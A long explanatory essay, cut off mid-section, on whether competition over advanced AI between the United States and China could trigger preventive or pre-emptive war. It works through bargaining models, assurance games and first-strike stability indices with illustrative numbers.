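# Crisis stability in AI competition: what existing models say about capability shifts and the risk of escalation

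## What crisis stability is and why AI competition raises the question

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a confrontation has a strong incentive to attack first or escalate. The term comes from nuclear strategy. During the Cold War, analysts worried that the United States or the Soviet Union might start a war it did not want because it feared the other was about to start one. Competition over advanced artificial intelligence, chiefly between the United States and China, raises a similar worry. If one country seems close to building AI that would let it dominate the other, its rival may have reason to attack while it still can, and the leader has reason to expect such an attack. Most of the relevant models come from international relations, nuclear strategy and the study of arms races, and were developed with other weapons in mind.

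### Crisis stability, arms-race stability and strategic stability

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the first long account of crisis stability in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) retraces the argument. If one side's nuclear weapons can destroy the other's before launch, striking first brings an advantage, and each side knows that this is also true for its opponent. So a state that would rather not fight may still strike, because it judges striking less risky than waiting to be struck. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". The fear may lead to war once something else has strained relations, but Schelling never claimed that it was the main cause of war.

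Cold War analysts mostly studied what they could quantify, such as the hardness of missile silos and the accuracy of missiles. They modelled nuclear exchanges to see whether a side did better by attacking or by waiting. Acton regards stability in this technical sense as necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, because pressure, bad advice and misread signals also affect a decision to strike. CISSM, a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland, warns that the routine steps each side takes to ready its forces can also undercut its diplomats' efforts to prevent a war.

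Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong incentive to build up its capabilities in response to the other. A rivalry can lack it and still be stable in a crisis. In the 1970s the Soviet Union kept enlarging its arsenal after its forces could already survive an attack and retaliate. Yet Acton judges that the superpowers' crises were generally stable enough for the fear of nuclear war to hold both sides back.

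Acton nonetheless traces both kinds of instability to the same fear, which states can act on over different timescales. A state that fears for its weapons can fire them within minutes or days. It can put them on alert within hours or days, as China did in October 1969, when its defence minister thought a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. Over months, it can move existing weapons, as Khrushchev did when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly because he had learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer. Over years, it can build new ones. If AI capability could change a great deal within months or weeks, a build-up would happen almost as fast as a crisis, and the two kinds of instability would be harder to distinguish.

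"Strategic stability" is a looser term. Acton, citing Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START talks, lists three common uses: crisis stability together with arms-race stability, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and peaceful relations generally. Governments often don't make clear which they mean. Acton adds that much of the Chinese literature treats balance and symmetry as part of the concept, and concludes that it does not apply directly to a relationship in which the United States is stronger. American and Chinese officials who both endorse strategic stability may therefore have agreed on very little.

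Acton defines crisis stability more narrowly than the start of this section does. In his definition, a crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. He argues, with good reason, that different motives for striking call for different remedies, and that a single label would hide this. But his definition excludes what many writers on AI fear most. A government that bombed a rival's data centres would probably be worried about what the rival could do in a year or two, not about an imminent attack. The wider definition covers that case, and it avoids Acton's objection as long as we distinguish between the motives.

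### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the other side is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's air strike on Egyptian airfields on 5 June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, though historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. No state has used nuclear weapons pre-emptively, but the superpowers planned to. Acton notes that early American war plans relied heavily on pre-emption and that Soviet plans in the 1960s relied on it exclusively, not least because Moscow was convinced that Washington intended the same.

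A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it had begun to operate. Israel attacked because its government feared that the reactor would one day help Iraq produce nuclear weapons, which it did not yet have.

A state tempted to pre-empt may calm down if it learns that no attack is coming. But a state tempted by prevention may believe its rival's assurances and still attack, because the rival could change its mind once it was stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

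Writers on AI do not always distinguish between preemptive and preventive attacks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses "preemptive" for an attack on American data centres and chip plants that would stop a project before it produced a superintelligent system. By the definitions above, that attack is preventive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) refers to preventive war and offers the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent, in which the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept the prospect of a rival gaining a decisive advantage. The precedent is only partial, because the United States blockaded Cuba and threatened stronger action but did not bomb the missile sites.

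### Payoffs, equilibrium and two simple games

Game theory can be used to analyze whether a state has an incentive to attack. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives illustrative payoffs for two decisions about nuclear weapons, whether to build them and whether to use them.

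Building lowers a state's payoff by 1, but a state that builds while its rival does not can take 2 from the rival. If both build, they end in a standoff where each loses 1 and gains nothing. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by holding back. So A builds whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. The only equilibrium of this game, the prisoner's dilemma, is for both to build, although both would prefer that neither did. Better information about the rival would not help, since a state certain of its rival's restraint would still build. If the choice were between attacking and waiting, with the same pattern of payoffs, the confrontation would have no crisis stability.

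If both states have the weapons, each could retaliate after an attack, but a first strike would destroy part of the other's arsenal and so weaken its retaliation.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B waits, A does best to wait too, because B would retaliate against a strike and A would lose 2. If B strikes, A does best to strike too, because it loses 4 that way and 5 if it waits. This is an assurance game, which the post calls a stag hunt and Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In one equilibrium both sides wait, and in the other both strike. Both sides prefer the first.

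A state's choice in this game depends on how likely it thinks the other is to strike. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B striking. For A, waiting is then worth −5*q*, and striking is worth −2(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = −2 − 2*q*. Waiting is better for A when *q* is below two thirds.

Suppose A acquires the means to destroy more of B's arsenal, so that A loses only 0.5 by striking while B waits. The same calculation now gives a threshold of one third. A is no more hostile than before and still prefers peace to any kind of war, but a much weaker suspicion is enough to make it strike. B can do the same calculation, so it has more reason to fear A, which is the reciprocal fear Schelling described.

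Analysts disagree about which game describes the race to build advanced AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that a single model can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain a country expects from speeding up exceeds the danger its haste creates for everyone, and an assurance game when the danger is greater.

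Neither table includes time. Each side chooses once, and the payoffs are fixed. A preventive attacker's payoffs get worse the longer it waits, so a model of its decision has to include that decline.

### What the competition is over

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues report that many expect it within a decade and a few maintain that it has already arrived. Superintelligence, so far only a theoretical possibility, is AI far more capable than people in all strategically important fields. An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that begins when AI does the work of improving AI, so that each generation of systems helps build the next one faster. Some writers think this could make the step from AGI to superintelligence short.

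A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over every rival. Katzke and Futerman, who write about a decisive *military* advantage, argue that superintelligence would confer one only if two conditions held. Military capability would have to increase very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise build their own systems and keep rough parity. Superintelligence would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still threaten to destroy its enemy's cities is not at that enemy's mercy. Neither condition is certain to hold, but a government's belief that both will may be enough to undermine crisis stability.

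### Two ways for AI to cause a crisis

Armed forces can put AI into weapons, warning systems and command, which changes how a crisis unfolds once something else has started it. Rendall and colleagues describe several dangers. Automation speeds up fighting and leaves leaders less time to decide. A nuclear power that is losing ground might hand launch decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A cyberattack might secretly cripple one side's forces, so that both sides enter a confrontation expecting to win. None of this requires AGI, and much of it fits existing theory quite well, because faster weapons and hidden damage change the payoffs in the second table or each side's beliefs.

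A crisis can also arise over a rival's AI programme itself. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could break nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed country would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might then attack the project's infrastructure with cyber operations or conventional weapons, hoping that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. It would have to act before the project succeeded, and might have to guess when that would be.

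Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis over the island would be partly about AI, and both armed forces would also be using AI to fight it. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chances that such a crisis turns into war.

Far fewer models exist of a crisis over a rival's AI programme. According to Rendall and colleagues, international relations scholars have concentrated overwhelmingly on narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular domains. Some formal work does model the race itself. Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, for instance, adds shared dangers that accumulate over time and could make cooperation possible. But models of the race do not necessarily cover crises. In the game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, each country can only speed up or keep to a baseline pace. War between great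 powers is included as part of the harm both countries suffer if either speeds up, but neither can choose to attack. The model therefore offers some insight into arms-race stability but almost none into crisis stability.

### Where the views part

Disagreement about whether AI competition is stable starts with how fast and how visibly capability shifts. Gradual gains would give a state that is behind time to respond, while a sudden jump might not. The effect of visibility is harder to judge. AI capability cannot be counted like planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead, and Rendall and colleagues think this could lead to miscalculation. But they also think a preventive attack would be especially likely if a rival's intelligence explosion were plain to see. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses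 whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

How attractive an attack would be is also disputed. Large data centres are easy to spot, but destroying them might not end a programme, and both China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A government that accepted every premise about superintelligence might still decide that an attack would be too risky or achieve too little.

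The remaining dispute is over whether rivals can read each other's intentions, because restraint in an assurance game depends on it. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. But Americans in politics and the technology industry talk of a race already under way, and if Chinese leaders come to believe them, they may feel compelled to join one.

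## The view that a sudden shift in power invites preventive attack

Thucydides traced the Peloponnesian War to Spartan fear of a growing Athens, and historians have blamed wars on shifting power ever since. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) quotes A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every great-power war between 1848 and 1918 started as a preventive war. Writers who think AI competition could end in war mostly rely on a modern form of this explanation, the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a failed negotiation. In this model, a state that expects to decline attacks only if a certain condition holds, and that condition depends much more on the speed of the shift than on its total size.

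### Why war is a puzzle

Governments know before they start a war that it will be costly. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops two rational governments from agreeing in advance on roughly the outcome they expect and avoiding the cost of fighting. In his example, two players must divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

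More generally, suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability *p*, and that war would inflict losses of *a* on A and *b* on B, as fractions of the value of what they are fighting over. A does better from peace than from war if its share is above *p* − *a*, and B does if A's share is below *p* + *b*. The settlements between those two points make up the bargaining range, which has width *a* + *b*, so some settlement is better than war for both sides whenever war causes any losses.

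This result assumes that leaders do not seek risk and that they can divide whatever is in dispute. Fearon thinks the second assumption is more plausible than it looks, because states can link one issue to another or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

A government's expected gain from a war does not fully explain why it fought, since it could have gained more from a deal. Fearon argues that an expected power shift does not by itself explain a preventive attack either, because the rising state does not want a war while it is still weak and could offer concessions to prevent one. A full explanation has to show why no such offer would be enough.

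Fearon finds two convincing reasons for bargaining to fail. One is private information, since states can gain by misrepresenting their strength or resolve, and the other is the commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that scholars have relied too heavily on private information. His main example is the approach of war in 1939. Britain did not know what would satisfy Hitler, so it made growing concessions to find out. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident that they understood his aims and therefore more willing to fight. Standard models of private information cannot explain a war that came closer as uncertainty fell, because in those models states that know everything about each other always settle.

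### The condition for attack

In Fearon's account of the commitment problem, the declining state expects its rival to demand more once the rival is stronger, as almost any state would. Neither state hides anything or changes its motives, and the declining state has no special reason to think its rival malicious.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. The declining state would win a war with probability *p* if it attacked now and *p*′ if it waited one period. War would reduce its payoff by *c* per period. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period.

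1. If the declining state attacks now, it has a chance *p* of taking the whole prize for good. Receiving 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, so war is worth (*p* − *c*)/(1 − δ).
2. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it in this period is the whole prize, which is worth 1.
3. In the next period the rising state offers just enough to avoid war. That offer is worth (*p*′ − *c*)/(1 − δ) when it comes, and δ times as much today.
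4. The declining state therefore attacks if (*p* − *c*)/(1 − δ) is greater than 1 + δ(*p*′ − *c*)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

*p* − δ*p*′ > (1 − δ)(1 + *c*).

The commitment problem arises at the third step. The rising state would gladly promise more than the minimum, because a war now would hurt it too. But nobody can force it to keep the promise, and the declining state can foresee that the rising state will do better by conceding less once it is stronger.

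Powell derives a more general condition. Bargaining fails when the power shift in a single period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total value to be divided minus what each side could secure by fighting. Powell's condition requires a larger shift than the condition above does, because Powell lets the rising state offer everything it could credibly give up later, not only the minimum.

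### The same shift at two speeds

This example uses hypothetical numbers. The discount factor is 0.9, and war reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.1 per period, so the right-hand side of the condition is 0.1 × 1.1, or 0.11. The declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2, either all at once or in eight equal steps.

| | One step | First of eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning now | 0.6 | 0.6 |
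| Chance of winning next period | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| *p* − 0.9*p*′ | 0.42 | 0.105 |
| Threshold for attack | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Share of this period's prize needed to avoid war | 4.1 | 0.95 |
| Result | War | Peace |

When the shift comes in one step, war is worth 5 to the declining state, while peace is worth at most 1.9. To make up the difference, the rising state would have to hand over about four times as much as there is to divide. When the shift is spread over eight steps, the highest figure is 0.105, at the first step, which is just below the threshold.

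To keep the peace, the rising state still has to give up 95 percent of the prize in the first period and 5 percentage points less in each period after that, down to 60 percent in the eighth. Once the shift is over, it has to give up only 10 percent. Seven equal steps would be slightly too fast, since the figure for the first step is 0.111.

The total loss of power is the same at both speeds. A fast shift causes war because the rising state can compensate its rival only from the current period's prize, which is too small to make up for a permanent loss. If a period is a year, the peaceful shift takes eight years, and an intelligence explosion would be much faster.

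Powell's condition gives the same two outcomes. If war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.1 per period, the surplus is worth 2. By Powell's measure, the one-step shift is worth 3.3, which is more than the surplus, and the first of the eight steps is worth 0.15, which is less. The result therefore does not depend on assuming that the rising state will later offer no more than the minimum.

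### First-strike advantages

The last section separated preventive from pre-emptive attack, but Powell shows that a shift in power can cause both. When striking first improves a state's chance of winning, a state that negotiates gives its rival the opportunity to strike first instead. This shifts power towards the rival even if neither side builds new weapons.

In Fearon's model, the advantage of attacking first is the difference between A's probability of winning if it attacks first and its probability of winning if B does. If this difference is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war, every possible settlement leaves at least one side better off attacking. With costs of 0.1 each, a difference of more than 0.2 would be enough.

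Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other disputes harder to settle.

Preemptive and preventive attacks can require different remedies even though they share a condition. Pulling troops back from a border can remove the advantage of surprise, but it does not reassure a state that expects its rival to overtake it within a few years.

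### Shifts that a rival may be hiding

In the discussion so far, power has shifted without anyone choosing it, as it might through economic growth. But a government or company chooses to start an AI project, and may be able to hide that choice.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a state that chooses whether to invest in greater military power. If its rival can see the investment, peace prevails because the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. They also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely it is that the target was not arming. An effective threat deters most states from arming, so many of those that still look suspicious are innocent. Their historical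 case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

In the illustration, even a small suspicion may be enough to cause an attack. Suppose the declining state fears a secret project that would cut its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.2 by the next period, and assigns probability *q* to the project's existence. Its position next period is worth 5 if there is no project and 1 if there is one. Even if the rival hands over the whole prize now, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (5 − 4*q*), or 5.5 − 3.6*q*. War is worth 5, so the declining state attacks once *q* exceeds about 14 percent.

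Debs and Monteiro's result can be reconciled with the view of Rendall and colleagues that a visible intelligence explosion would make a preventive attack especially likely, because the two claims concern different moments. A government that sees a rival's plans early enough may be able to deter the rival from pursuing them, but it has missed that chance if it first sees an intelligence explosion already under way.

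### Bargaining over power itself

A rising state that cannot credibly promise to use its power with restraint could instead give some of it up. Chadefaux studies this option by comparing two versions of a two-period model. In the first, the states can bargain only over territory, and a large enough shift in power leads to war, as in Fearon and Powell. In the second, they can also bargain over the resources that determine who would win a war, and war never occurs in equilibrium, however large or rapid the expected shift. By giving up capabilities now, the rising state limits what it can demand later, so the other state does not have to rely on a promise.

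States have often made such bargains. Chadefaux's examples include the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles, and the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the superpowers negotiated over the missiles themselves. He also cites the French decision on 30 July 1914 to pull troops back ten kilometres from the German border. That one-sided restraint did not prevent war between France and Germany, which began within days.

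Chadefaux concludes that when a power shift does lead to war, negotiation over power must have been impossible or too burdensome, which can happen for reasons such as third parties and domestic politics. His basic model also separates goods that states enjoy from goods that win wars. AI chips are both, so a government that gave up half its data centres to reassure a rival would lose medical research and commercial services along with military potential.

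Katzke and Futerman would answer that the relevant bargain is much narrower. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy, and that verification has succeeded under those conditions in the past. This is one of the weaker parts of their case, because the companies trying to build the most capable systems also sell them, and use the same chips for both purposes.

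A second difficulty is that Chadefaux assumes power changes smoothly as resources change hands. Powell drops that assumption in a related model of Fearon's, where states bargain over territory that also affects their strength. If every small concession changes the balance only slightly, the states never fight. But bargaining can collapse if one concession includes a mountain pass that abruptly improves its owner's chances of winning. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, the jump in the chance of winning has to be at least 0.11 to guarantee war. Powell thinks jumps this large are not very plausible for rivers and ridges. Such jumps are easier to imagine in AI, if an intelligence explosion becomes possible above some quantity of computing power.

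### The argument applied to superintelligence

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's model directly. States normally have some reason to keep their agreements, because other states can punish violations by reducing trade or cooperation. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such punishment. Delaney thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that a country would gain such an advantage if it alone built superintelligence. In that case, rivals would have little reason to trust any promise it made beforehand and a strong reason to attack first. He calls this pre-emptive war, though by the definitions used here it is preventive.

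In Delaney's version, countries would much rather accept a rival's superintelligence than risk a nuclear war if its owner could somehow guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave them alone. He therefore thinks the best way to reduce the danger is to make such a guarantee credible.

He suggests two. The first is better lie detection, which could show that leaders intend to keep the treaties they sign. This would address insincerity, but in Fearon's model a leader who is sincere today can still have good reason to break the agreement in five years, and a successor may never have made the promise. The second is to train the superintelligence to refuse to help its owner subjugate other countries. That comes much closer to solving the problem, because the restriction would last after the power shift, provided that rivals could check it and the owner could not remove it. Rendall and colleagues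 also list binding commitments among the ways AGI might promote cooperation.

Delaney is less sure about transparency. He thinks common knowledge of what each side's AI can do would probably reduce the risk, but he notes that a country might learn something alarming. The example of Britain in 1939 is a reason to take that worry seriously.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, which Katzke and Futerman do not themselves claim. The second is that states understand the stakes and put their own survival first. If both are true, China or Russia would have the motive for attack described in the last section. Some supporters of American leadership have strengthened that motive. For example, Katzke and Futerman quote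 a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which urges democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

Katzke and Futerman think a rival might find it worth risking escalation to destroy enough infrastructure to erase the American lead, even if the attack did not end the American programme for good.

They name three conditions, any one of which would allow a state to race without a significant risk of war:

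- Its adversaries do not realise how important superintelligence is. This contradicts the assumption that states understand the stakes.
- It can keep the project secret. Katzke and Futerman think the scale of the project probably rules this out.
- Its adversaries believe they can win the race themselves. They would believe this only if the race were close, and then the state could not be sure of winning.

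The first condition conflicts with the racers' assumptions, but it is more realistic than that suggests. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that the methods behind today's language models will lead to superintelligence. But a striking demonstration could quickly end those doubts, possibly when the American lead was largest.

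Secrecy looks harder to achieve. IAPS expects that American security will be too weak to stop China from following technical progress inside American projects. Debs and Monteiro's model suggests that trying to hide a project could also backfire, because a rival that knew concealment was possible might attack on suspicion.

The third condition makes an attack less likely only while it lasts. A government that thinks it may still win the race does not expect to be the declining state. If it falls clearly behind, it loses that reason for restraint, and by then it may have spent years telling its officials that the race would decide the country's future.

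### Whether leaders would believe it and what an attack would cost

This argument depends on leaders expecting a large and sudden shift in power. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes preventive war less likely. They are only partly reassured, because the same complacency may lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

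Readers of Delaney's essay raised related doubts in the comments. One, who had investigated the question, put the chance of a decisive strategic advantage below 10 percent because reliably defeating a rival's nuclear forces is difficult. Another expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product for some time, with military uses spreading as gradually as those of computers did. If so, the shift in power would be closer to the illustration's eight-step case than to its single-step case. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon himself argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

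Even a government that believed a sudden shift was coming would need to know when to act. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably never be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. The bargaining model assumes that both states know *p* and *p*′ exactly, but a real government would have to estimate *p*′ for a technology that does not yet exist.

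Another objection is the cost of war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. The illustration gives this objection some support. A nuclear war could easily cost the declining state more than 0.5 per period, instead of the 0.1 used in the illustration. At that cost, the state would not attack even if its chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.2 in one step, because it would do better to take the whole prize for one period and get nothing afterward.

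But Fearon's model measures the costs of war against the value of what the states are fighting over. A leader who expects a rival's superintelligence to end their country's independence will accept much higher costs than they would in a trade dispute. An attacker that hoped for a limited war would also expect costs far below those of a nuclear exchange. Whether an attack is rational therefore depends on guesses about how bad losing the race would be and how far the rival would retaliate.

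The model also makes attacking look more attractive by assuming that war settles the matter permanently and the winner keeps the prize. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. If an attack on data centres delayed the rival by only a year or two, the attacker would suffer much of the harm of war for a small part of the benefit, and would face the same decision again against an angrier opponent.

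### Preserving a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine the political side of the problem in their RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They identify variables that shape the risk of preventive war, apply them to AGI, and consider three scenarios in which pressure for such a war might lead to one. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They base this judgement on theory and scenarios, since there is no record of past AGI races from which to estimate a frequency.

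They also find that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. Katzke and Futerman worry mainly about the country that is behind, but the bargaining model gives a reason to worry about the leader too. In the model, a country that has AGI while its rival does not is the declining state, because its relative strength will fall when the rival catches up. If its chance of winning a war would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 in one step, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.35, well above the threshold of 0.11. The leader would probably also expect to suffer less in a war than a country without AGI would.

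Powell describes another motive for attack that doesn't require a shift in power. A state may decide that deterring a threat year after year would cost more than a war to eliminate it. The holder of an AGI monopoly might make that comparison if it would otherwise have to guard indefinitely against every new foreign project. Still, the United States held a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it.

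According to the newsletter Import AI, Burdette and Demelash's work implies that the risk of war is greatest if leaders believe in powerful AI, which creates a dilemma for people who advise governments. They can tell leaders how much AI could change the world, which might make leaders more willing to attack, or keep quiet and leave them unprepared, hoping that powerful AI will somehow bring stability when it arrives. Advisers may have little choice, since companies and politicians already make large claims about AI in public.

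Rendall and colleagues expect that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, and the bargaining model also offers a possible reason. Control of the island's chip industry would affect which side was stronger later, much as control of the Golan Heights did for Israel and Syria in 1967. The more important AI chips became to military power, the less either government could concede over Taiwan without weakening its position in the next dispute.

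## The view that survivable nuclear forces decide whether a crisis is stable

In the bargaining model, a government decides whether to fight partly by estimating its chance of winning. Nuclear weapons make that estimate less important, because a country that has lost every battle can still destroy its enemy's cities. Many strategists therefore think a crisis between nuclear powers is stable as long as each has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that could survive an attack and inflict unacceptable damage in return. On this view, the main question about AI is whether it could put those forces at risk.

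Fearon, whose 1995 model the last section used, defends this view in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his essay in the 2025 Perry World House collection. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength decide the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the stakes. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival, and the rival would have much less reason to attack preventively.

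### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling introduced the idea of stability in a 1958 paper, two years before his book. In a simple version of his argument, a state loses 40 if it strikes first, because some of its rival's weapons survive and retaliate, 100 if the rival strikes first, and nothing if neither strikes. If the state assigns probability *q* to an attack by the rival, its expected loss is 100*q* from waiting and 40 from striking, so it does better by striking when *q* is above 40 percent. If the rival protects its weapons better, so that the state would lose 90 by striking first, striking is the better choice only when *q* is above 90 percent.

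A state's temptation to strike first depends on how well its rival's weapons are protected. When the United States put missiles on submarines, it made a first strike more dangerous for the Soviet Union. American leaders then had less reason to fear such a strike, and so less reason to strike first. Each superpower could therefore benefit when the other's retaliatory forces became better protected.

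*Keynes Goes Nuclear* traces the concept of stability to Schelling's training in Keynesian macroeconomics in the late 1940s. Keynesian economists studied how an economy adjusts after a disturbance, and Schelling treated deterrence as a similar process. This history challenges the common belief that stability was inherent in the logic of rational deterrence.

For example, suppose a false alarm leads each side to raise its estimate of the chance that the other will attack from zero to 10 percent. Each then learns that the other is more afraid, and adds half of whatever the other has just added. The increases are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which sum to 20 percentage points. If each side adds four fifths instead of half, they sum to 50. That is enough for war if the threshold for attacking is 40 percent, but not if it is 90 percent. More survivable weapons raise the threshold and also give each side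 less reason to think that a frightened rival will attack.

### The first-strike stability index

Analysts at the RAND Corporation turned this comparison into a way of assessing real arsenals. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it could fare if it waited and risked an enemy strike. Kent and Thaler developed the method further in *First-Strike Stability* (1989). They defined first-strike stability as a situation in which neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first.

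The basic calculation has four steps:

1. Model a first strike by one side, count the weapons its enemy has left, and estimate the damage from retaliation. This is the cost of going first.
2. Model a first strike by the enemy, and estimate the damage to the same side. This is the cost of going second.
3. Divide the cost of going first by the cost of going second.
4. Do the same for the other side and multiply the two ratios.

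An index near 1 means neither side gains much by going first. If each side would lose 40 by going first and 100 by going second, each ratio is 0.4 and the index is 0.16. If the losses are 90 and 100, the index is 0.81. If one side has a ratio of 0.9 and the other 0.4, the index is 0.36, so one vulnerable arsenal is enough to produce a low score. Each side's ratio is also its threshold in Schelling's model.

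Some models of this kind also count an attacker's failure to damage its enemy as a loss. The analyst then has to decide how much a government cares about hurting its enemy compared with protecting its own people, which nobody can measure directly.

Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s. They also found that reducing the number of weapons alone did little for stability and could make it worse, because the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more. For example, a treaty that removed submarines but left missiles in fixed silos would shrink both arsenals while making a first strike more tempting.

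Missile defence can have a similar effect. Suppose a country can shoot down 200 warheads. If its enemy attacks first with 1,000, 800 get through. If the country strikes first and leaves its enemy with only 250, 50 get through. The defence stops a fifth of a full attack but four fifths of a weakened retaliation, so it reduces the damage the country suffers by a much larger proportion if it strikes first. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences against the other superpower's missiles would generally erode stability. They thought a smaller system might protect against accidental launches and attacks by other countries without eroding stability, although the first phase of the planned American deployment seemed too large for that.

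The index measures how tempting a first strike would be. It leaves out how likely leaders think an attack is, what started the crisis, and the future changes in power that motivate a preventive attack. It also assumes that leaders weigh costs calmly, which frightened leaders may not do. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, applied models of how people make decisions to the same problem.

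Secure nuclear forces may make conventional war more likely, because each side may feel safer fighting with other weapons if it does not expect the war to become nuclear. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons dramatically reduces the probability of conventional war. So although secure nuclear forces remove one motive for attack, a government might be more willing to bomb a rival's data centres if both countries had them.

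### What AI would have to change

A hypothetical country has 200 fixed launchers and 100 mobile ones. An attacker fires two warheads at every launcher it can find, and each warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target. A launcher that the attacker finds therefore has a 9 percent chance of surviving (0.3 × 0.3).

| Launchers | Share the attacker finds | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 fixed | 100% | 18 |
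| 100 mobile, poor tracking | 20% | about 82 |
| 100 mobile, good tracking | 90% | about 18 |

With poor tracking, 80 mobile launchers escape because the attacker never finds them, and about 2 of the other 20 survive the attack. With good tracking, 10 escape and about 8 of the other 90 survive. More accurate warheads would help the attacker much less than better tracking. If each warhead had a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, only 2 fixed launchers would survive, but 80 mobile ones would still escape if tracking were poor.

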